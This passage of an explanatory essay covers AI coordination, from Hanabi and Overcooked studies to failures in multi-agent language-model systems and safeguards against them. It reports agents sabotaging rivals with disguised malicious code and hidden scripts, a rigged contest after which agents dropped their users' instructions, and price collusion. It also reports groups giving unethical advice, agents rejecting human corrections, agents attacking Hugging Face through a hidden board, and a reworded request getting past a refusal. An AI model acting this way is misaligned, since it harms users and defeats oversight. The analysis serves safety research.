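People, however, may habitually favor a lever because of its position. If 60% of people chose the leftmost lever and 30% the 0.9 lever, an agent paired with a random person would earn an average of 0.6 by choosing the leftmost lever and only 0.27 by choosing the 0.9 lever. Game theorists call an obvious choice like the leftmost lever a focal point. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to the same landmark without having arranged it. Other-play assumes that the players share no such background. The lever game therefore allows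 for two explanations when an agent trained only with AIs fails with people. They may be strangers like any others, or they may share habits that the agent has never encountered.

### From levers to cards

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give one another only a limited number of hints about which cards to play. A perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random starting point, and paired them with one another. They then asked 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with each of two bots.

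| Agents | With themselves | With separately trained AIs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | – |
| Other-play with extra training in judging cards | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 (best agent) |
| Self-play bot from earlier work | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |

The first row shows that AI agents, like people, can be difficult partners. The self-play agents were nearly perfect when playing with copies of themselves but almost useless when paired with each other, because each had developed its own code. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

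The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that only unfamiliarity matters, because that bot played well with separately trained AIs and badly with people. However, those AIs differed from it only in their random starting points, so they were not entirely unfamiliar. The people's skill also explains part of the drop. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experienced players score only about 18 to 23. But skill cannot easily explain the 6.6-point gap between the two bots, which played the same decks with members of the same club. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

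An earlier bot, designed by hand to play well with people, averaged about 15 points with them. Other-play scored about the same without any human data, although the players and decks were different.

### Overcooked

Much of the later research uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built for their 2019 study. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery.

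Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play or with a population of other agents, and another with a simple model of human play built from recordings of people playing together. The first two kinds did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated human. In a test with 60 people, the agent trained with the human model did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

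The self-play agents had become rigid. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. Using human data helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated human couldn't do.

Later methods varied the AI partners. In fictitious co-play, an agent trains with many self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, so its partners differ in habits and skill. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used training partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people tried four agents, and only the agent trained this way scored above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

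Carroll and colleagues had also considered that the human model might have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens.

### New kitchens and new cooks

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself, in randomly generated simulated kitchens that did not include the five standard ones. In those five, it still worked better with separately trained AIs than agents that had practised there did.

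Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in the two hardest kitchens, 40 in each. The new agent scored higher with them than fictitious co-play did but lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner's moves and learns to predict them. E3T had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the new agent as the better partner, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it adapted more to its partners, which lowers the score when those partners play poorly.

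The ranking of the two methods therefore changed when people replaced AIs as partners. This is evidence against simple transfer, but it is not decisive, because the tests with AIs covered all five kitchens and the tests with people covered only two. The results also show that an agent can get better at working with people without any human data or variety of partners.

Training in varied environments does not always prepare an agent for new partners, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Jha and colleagues' method on a task in which two players must reach the same goal and stay there. The agent handled new goal locations well, but performed worse with a new AI partner. When both the locations and the partners were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

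Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T to their method, but the average score in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by training a group of partners across many kitchens and then training a new agent with them. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what its partner will do.

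In the study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of the same two kitchens. The new agent achieved the highest average score with people, as it had with unfamiliar AIs. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents. Although it had trained only with AIs, it predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimates of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported.

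This is the clearest case of transfer, because the same method ranked first with both human and machine partners. But neither study compared its agent with one trained on human play, so the studies do not show whether human data would have helped more.

Overcooked scores are also an imperfect measure of cooperation. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people in 60-second games and found that scores were generally lower than when AIs played together. It attributed this to differences in the participants' experience, so a lower score with people needn't mean that cooperation failed. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game while human–AI pairs stayed level, because the agent could do most of the work alone. A high score may therefore reflect a capable agent more than good cooperation.

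*OvercookedV2* (2025) also suggests that an agent may fail with a new partner simply because it lacks practice in the positions that partner creates, whether or not it can read the partner's intentions. Even slight differences in how a partner moves or times its actions may lead to positions the agent has never seen.

### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human writing before they play any game, so they may have less need to invent private codes. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them at Hanabi, including OpenAI's o3 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each model got with copies of itself. In the equivalent test, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents had dropped from 24 points to under 3. But the language models played worse overall, and the best scored about 15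 to 18. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that in one-shot games without communication, copies of one model often coordinated well in pairs but much less reliably in larger teams.

If language models share conventions because they learned them from people, they should also coordinate more easily with people. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this, and other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a repeated game in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People usually take turns, but the older model GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It coordinated better when researchers prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing.

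Prediction also helped in Overcooked. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) converted a language model's reasoning into explicit decision rules. With human partners, the version that predicted the partner's behaviour and acted on the prediction had the highest average score in all five kitchens. If it expected the person to deliver a finished soup, for example, it started on the next one. Zhang and colleagues had found that removing prediction from their agent made it perform worse with unfamiliar AIs. An accurate process model of the partner therefore seems to help with both human and AI partners, which supports the practical version of the thesis better than a similarity in scores would.

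Some obstacles to cooperation are unrelated to the partner. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a real-time version of Overcooked that deducts points for missed orders. Even when playing alone, small models responded quickly but acted badly, and stronger ones often took too long to respond. In the paper's agent, a simple rule-based program chose actions while a language model analyzed the partner's behavior and revised the rules. This agent outperformed other language-model agents with both rule-based partners and people.

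### Are people a distinct kind of partner?

The argument for treating people as distinct from the usual training partners is that they adapt during a game, vary widely in skill and care about things the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which ruined her soup and earned no reward.

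But AIs can have all of these features too. A programmer can build a partner that learns, plays badly or always chooses tomatoes, and the same paper recommends adding partners with such preferences to the training group. If doing so closes the gap with people, the gap came from the choice of training partners. The case that people are distinct would be much stronger if the gap remained however varied the AI partners were.

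So far, the evidence favours unfamiliarity as the main difficulty, and people are usually less familiar to the agent than the AIs in the tests. Separately trained AIs can fail completely when paired, and the methods that help them cooperate often help with people too. But the Hanabi bot did well with other AIs and badly with people, so cross-play is an incomplete test. Hu and colleagues themselves treat success in cross-play as necessary but not sufficient for cooperation with people.

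A better comparison would match the human and machine partners. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) has a suitable design, although it studies negotiation in a game of conquest. Forty people played a total of 82 games, each game against three language-model agents, and the researchers then reran the games from the same starting positions with a language model in the person's place. In a cooperative version, that language model would also need to be as skilled as the person and as unfamiliar to the other agents.

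Because tests with real people are costly and hard to repeat, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built simulated humans for Hanabi from a large collection of human games. These can be used to test whether an agent copes with typical human moves, but they may fail to capture how people adapt to the agent, as happened with the simulated human in Carroll and colleagues' study.

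Even perfect transfer in these games would support the thesis only for peers. The person in the kitchen cannot reject the agent's soup or switch the agent off, so the results don't show whether the same training would make an agent easier to oversee. The score also can't settle how the agent should treat the cook who wants tomatoes. An AI partner with the same preference would be just as hard to work with, and the same training might prepare an agent for both. But if the agent is there to help the person, it should make tomato soup even when onion soup earns more points.

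## How groups of AI agents fail to coordinate

The two cooks in a kitchen game share one score and one recipe. Agents at work can number in the dozens, and they may serve people who want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the failures of such groups by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate:

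- *Miscoordination:* agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together.
- *Conflict:* agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although another outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- *Collusion:* agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Miscoordination and conflict have rough counterparts in the oversight of a single agent. A developer and an agent that want the same fix can misunderstand each other, and an agent that pursues a flawed goal is in conflict with its developer. Collusion requires two parties whose cooperation harms a third, so it becomes possible only when another participant is added, such as an AI reviewer that checks the agent's work for the developer. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but think more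 capable agents might make conflict and collusion worse.

One experiment illustrates miscoordination with two GPT-3.5 models that chose how a car should make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, a convention the experiment attributed to India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed a rule that works if everyone else follows it. A developer who writes 3/4 for 3 April can have the same problem with an agent that reads it as 4 March. The researchers created the clash on purpose, in old models, so the failure rate is weak evidence of what would happen on real roads.

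### What goes wrong in failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied groups of agents that nobody had set up to conflict. They read 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did, and derived the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three families. They also published more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents.

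| Family | Examples | Counterpart with one supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or repeats steps it has finished | Close, since a lone agent can do both |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input, or doesn't ask about an unclear request | Partial, since an agent can also ignore or fail to question its developer |
| Verification | Nobody checks a result properly before accepting it | Close, since developers also skim changes |

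All the traces come from groups, so they don't show how often a lone agent would have failed at the same tasks in the same way. The middle family is the best evidence that coordination adds failures of its own. Developers use these frameworks, so this evidence is more relevant to deployment than the driving scenes are.

MAST is also a better guide to the three coding agents than to the buyer's and seller's negotiators. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents have separate principals and private information, some MAST failures do not arise, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, but new ones do, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

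In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), many of the failures came from agents that acted without checking what a partner knew. The paper sorts descriptions of failures into 16 themes, one of which, moving before confirming the layout, has 109 descriptions. The tasks were puzzles such as mazes and crosswords, which are very different from most paid work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents whose criticism of one another suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents at the end of a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. A developer makes the same mistake when she approves a change because its summary sounds certain.

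### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Some teams had an orchestrator, some consisted of peers that debated until they agreed, and some had both. In a fourth arrangement, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. Every arrangement had the same tools and computing budget, so a team that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the task.

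On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. But the results ranged from 80.8% better, for an orchestrated team doing financial analysis, to 70.0% worse, for independent agents on a planning task. The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets.

| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
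| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it means looking up a recipe, placing the materials and making the object, in that order. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

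Kim and colleagues propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. In the table, peers improved on a single agent that completed 62.9% of the office tasks. In the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, orchestrated teams did 19% worse than a single agent that succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold accounts for about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. Earlier studies cited in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that gains can level off or reverse as the number of agents grows.

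Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

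Human oversight has a similar overhead, because an agent that stops to explain each step to its developer has less capacity left for the work. The study's tasks resemble ordinary office and programming work, but its fixed budget is less realistic, because people who use a team of agents usually accept that it will use more resources than a single agent. The study may therefore understate what teams can do for them.

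### Bug hunters and game designers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with much larger groups, including one in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings counted. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

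That is about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws the group found were in places where the lone agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable where both had searched. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other. None of the 45 agents relied on another's work being correct, so one agent missing a flaw didn't spoil the others' searches.

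Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, a task in which the agents needed one another's work. They proposed changes through pull requests, which someone had to merge into the shared code. The fraction merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

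Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a lot of shared code. Every game the agents built was still bad, with a confusing interface and a pace that didn't suit human players. The merge rate therefore measures how well agents avoid conflicting changes, which is only part of making something useful together.

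Changes can also pile up unmerged under human oversight, but usually because the reviewer has no time to read them, whereas these agents had time but made incompatible changes. Pull requests are standard in real software projects, although few firms would leave 80 agents alone for 12 hours with vague instructions. Carlini's 16 agents had a much more specific goal, to build a working compiler, and they achieved it.

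### Copies that choose alike

Agents that share a model and a set of instructions often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment named their branch (a separate line of work in the code) "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws scenes by following rays of light. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

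Similarity can be an advantage, as it would be for copies that think alike in the lever game. It becomes a problem when agents have to make different choices, such as when they pick branch names or take turns on a shared machine. Anthropic let agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs, or about one in 20,500.

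A developer's attention is also limited, and a hundred agents could flood her approval queue in the same way. A similar failure could therefore occur when overseeing many agents, but not when overseeing one. Shared queues are common in practice, but deployed agents would often have another way to communicate, and the figure comes from a single run.

In another experiment, the agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if they both do it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

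Anthropic also tested agents as competitors in a market. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

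The agreement on minimum prices is clearly collusion. The silent matching is harder to interpret, because identical sellers competing hard would also end up charging the same price, close to wholesale. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but doesn't say how far above wholesale the prices settled. Real sellers also differ in their costs and products, which makes matching harder to sustain. But Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their case studies of algorithmic collusion. A developer could face a comparable problem once it runs two agents instead of one. For example, a coding agent and an AI reviewer that both benefit when changes pass might settle into easy approvals without communicating about it.

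### What three reviewers miss

Correlated failures can arise because agents share a model, a context or an environment, and they matter most when one agent's job is to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three reviewers check every change to the payments program, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

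If the reviewers are identical, they all miss the same faults, and 10% get through. The second and third reviewers have added nothing.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose the reviewers act as one on a share *s* of the faults and independently on the rest. The share that all three miss is then

0.1*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.2, this comes to about 2.1%, or 21 times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because even a hundred would miss 2%. A developer could estimate *s* from the share of one reviewer's missed faults that a second reviewer also missed. That share would be 10% for independent reviewers, 100% for identical ones and 28% when *s* is 0.2.

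The calculation is the same for people. Three tired developers who all read the same misleading summary will probably miss the same fault. But people differ more in training and experience than copies of a model do, so *s* is probably lower for them. Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than humans would. It also expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. It doesn't give a measured value of *s* to support either expectation.

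Agents can also make the same error by relying on the same source. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes an experiment in which two agents rightly rejected a suspicious request. But both had relied on the same signal of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and they treated their agreement as a second check. Two human supervisors would make the same mistake if they both confirmed a caller's identity by phoning the number the caller gave them.

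### Facts that only one agent has

Agents can also agree too easily when their information differs. Anthropic tested this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was clearly better.

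Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and using information rather than at reasoning from it.

Human committees fail in the same way, and something similar can happen between a supervisor and an agent, as in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game. The hidden-profile tasks involve realistic choices, but the researchers arranged the facts to mislead, and most real groups don't face facts that mislead so neatly.

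An agent with unusual information may be wrong or lying, so listening to it more is not a complete solution. In another test by Anthropic, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that simply trusted others more would do better with hidden profiles but worse with liars. A developer must likewise decide how much to trust an agent when its report contradicts her own impression of the code.

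Agreement within a group can also weaken human oversight directly. Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a chat and work on open-ended goals for eight hours a day. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. In a game, they voted out an agent because of a technical failure and let the vote stand after an administrator explained what had happened.

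A lone agent could also reject a correction, but these agents had messages from one another that seemed to confirm their view. The Village is not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. But in some ways it is closer to deployment than a vote among four agents is, because its agents have real tools and keep working for weeks.

### Three agents and one program

The agents in the experiments on games and hidden profiles shared a goal. Anthropic also tested agents whose goals conflicted, in a setup inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

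With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that being capable and being cooperative are separate qualities, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner.

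Some of these tactics would also work against a human supervisor. One agent gave its script an innocent-looking name so that the other agents would not find it and stop it, and an agent could hide a script from a developer in the same way. Of Anthropic's experiments, this one is probably the most similar to real deployment, because firms do give agents wide permissions and contradictory instructions. But the researchers chose to give these agents contradictory instructions, so the results don't show how often such fights occur.

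In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the Go and TypeScript agents stopped following their users' instructions.

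The agents coordinated successfully, in that they stopped fighting, agreed on a procedure and kept to the result. But none of the users had authorised the contest, and one of them may have needed TypeScript because her staff know no other language. If a single agent abandoned its task because of a deal with a stranger, its developer would call that a failure of oversight. Training agents to settle disputes among themselves could therefore make them less faithful to their principals, which is a problem for the practical version of the thesis. The truces that ended with a request for human help avoided this problem because they stopped the fight and left the decision to people.

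### More effective but less ethical

Agrawal and colleagues showed theoretically that agents which defer when alone may not do so in a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question with actual models by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to groups in which each agent had a role, such as manager, cost analyst or programmer. Ten tasks were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two involved writing software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

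In each task, the most profitable solution was in tension with ethical behaviour. A language model graded the ethics of the business advice against principles adapted from Claude's constitution. With Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. When a bank asked how to make more money from loans, for example, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the group scored 0.8 and 0.35. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory, and suggested a financial-health programme instead. The group proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing.

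Groups of agents scored lower on ethics than single agents, partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without relying on the model's grades also found the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

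The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow parts, and agents that did only web searches or financial projections didn't consider the ethics of the whole task. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Second, reviewers deferred to their colleagues. In one run, an agent wrote a balanced method for ranking news, then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

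Both causes have parallels in human oversight. A developer can leave an important constraint out of a narrow instruction, and reviewers who accept a change because existing tests pass behave much like some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. But silencing the objectors requires a group, since a lone agent has no other agents to remove from a mailing list.

The gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings when Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with the newer Opus 4.5.

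| Setting | Group's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The researchers found no general gap between groups and single agents for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, but these models are poor comparisons because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the required format. The results refute the claim that a group of well-behaved agents always behaves well, but they don't show that groups are generally worse. A gap remains in news recommendations, which shows that better training of individual agents doesn't reliably remove it. The tasks resemble real business problems, but the researchers selected them because they put profit and ethics in conflict, which most office work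 doesn't.

### Tools, peers and hierarchy

To explain its mixed results, Anthropic proposes that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result, but do badly when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

If this is right, the important difference may be whether a group has a hierarchy, not whether it includes a human. In the grid of cases from the start, an orchestrator with a subagent would have more in common with a developer and her agent than with two AI negotiators. The methods people use to supervise agents might then also work for orchestrators, while peers would need other methods.

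Experiments give limited support to the idea that putting one agent in charge helps. In some versions of the game experiment, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents each and found that hierarchical ones scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams with an orchestrator did better than teams of peers on two kinds of task and worse on three.

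A defender of the idea can reply that calling one agent the chief executive doesn't turn the others into its tools. The chief executive could hand out assignments, but the assignments still depended on one another. It seems to matter more whether an agent can finish its part without knowing what the others are doing. Orchestrated teams and peers both did well at financial analysis, which can be divided this way, and badly at crafting in Minecraft, which can't. The 45 bug hunters had no hierarchy except an arbiter, yet they worked well because their searches were separate.

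Hierarchy matters more in a conflict. No agent in the conflict over the Python program had the authority to choose the language, and no division of the work would have satisfied all three users. An orchestrator could have ended the conflict only if the users, or an employer they shared, had given it the authority to overrule the users' instructions.

None of these studies compared a group led by a person with one led by an AI, so they cannot show that a human leader would make no difference. Anthropic thinks its models currently need significant human direction to make a good game, which suggests that a human chief executive might have helped even though an AI one did not. A study could test this by giving the same group of agents a human leader, an AI leader or no leader, with the same information and powers for both kinds of leader, and comparing the games.

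## Which safeguards work for both

If the practical version of the thesis is right, the safeguards a developer uses for one agent will also protect her when she runs many. We can test this with five common safeguards: limiting an agent's permissions, approving its actions, monitoring its activity, interrupting it, and giving it an identity that links each action to the agent and the person who authorised it. Each safeguard also needs somebody with the authority to apply it, which is easier to arrange within one firm than across several.

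### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) summarises what OpenAI's researchers disclosed at a security conference on 5 August. The agents were meant to work independently, but they coordinated through a hidden message board and began to call themselves a "swarm". They seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck on their tasks.

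Some of what went wrong was a failure of human oversight. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring during these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. OpenAI also once cleared the agents' message board without noticing it existed, and the agents later set it up again. A single agent could have misbehaved unnoticed under the same conditions.

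Other parts of the incident required a group. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. Some used attack methods that others had shared, which may have let them do things they could not have done alone. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, the deference that makes an agent easier for an orchestrator to supervise also made it more likely to follow its peers into misbehavior.

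Nobody knows how much of the attack resulted from the agents' influence on one another. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case many of them might have attacked without encouragement.

To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to compare four conditions, with monitoring on or off and with the agents in contact or isolated. The incident covers only the condition with monitoring off and the agents in contact, so it cannot show whether monitoring works for groups.

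### Six agents with several owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a smaller setting in which people and agents dealt with one another directly. Six agents ran on a shared chat server for two weeks, with email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. Each had an owner but was also supposed to help any researcher who asked, and nobody had to approve its individual actions. Twenty researchers made requests, some harmless and some meant to find weaknesses.

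The study documents ten security failures and six cases in which agents behaved safely. In one failure, an agent gave 124 email records to a researcher who was not its owner. In one of the safe cases, an agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and another agent, and warned that agent. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to.

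Agents can therefore spread caution as well as misconduct. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The cases in *Agents of Chaos* came from a small study in which researchers looked for weaknesses, so they don't show how often agents spread either caution or misconduct.

### Limited permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its current task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes this principle as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on how to manage agents. It works for both problems because software can enforce it whether a person or another AI agent makes the request. In Shapira's study, an agent refused to share emails that contained bank details, but released them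 when a researcher reworded the request. A technical block on sending those emails would not have depended on the wording.

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to use another agent's. Suppose a testing agent cannot change live records in the payments program, so it asks the deployment agent, which can, to run a cleanup. The deployment agent assumes the request is legitimate and deletes records the developer wanted to keep. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. If ten agents each hold a different permission and carry out one another's requests without checking, each can in effect use all ten.

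Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another. They also want agents to check whether their principal has authorised each sensitive action. People can trick a colleague into misusing a permission, but language models are particularly susceptible to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

The ability to contact other agents is also a permission. Limits on an agent's network and file access protect the systems around it. When a developer runs several agents, those limits also have to cover any place where one agent can leave something for another to read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to be in contact, but enforcement of that rule failed.

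### Human approval

Approval carries over for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a database. It works less well for routine actions, because more agents make more requests while a reviewer's attention stays limited. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, express the requirement as

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

Oversight requires that V(agents) ≤ G × V(human), where V(agents) is the variety of behaviour that people have to deal with, V(human) is the variety they can handle unaided, and G is the factor by which tools such as summaries and automatic sorting extend their capacity. This condition is a version of Ashby's law of requisite variety, and it has to hold at the busiest moment as well as on average.

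The number of requests can serve as a rough measure of variety. Suppose 1,200 agents each make 12 requests an hour, and a reviewer can check 30 an hour properly. Twenty-four reviewers can check 720 of the 14,400 requests, so G has to be at least 20. Software could achieve this by deciding the low-risk requests and passing only 5% to people. Safety then depends on whether the software recognises the risky requests.

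Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. This would protect the quality of review by limiting how much the agents can do. A firm that bought a thousand agents to save time may resist that limit.

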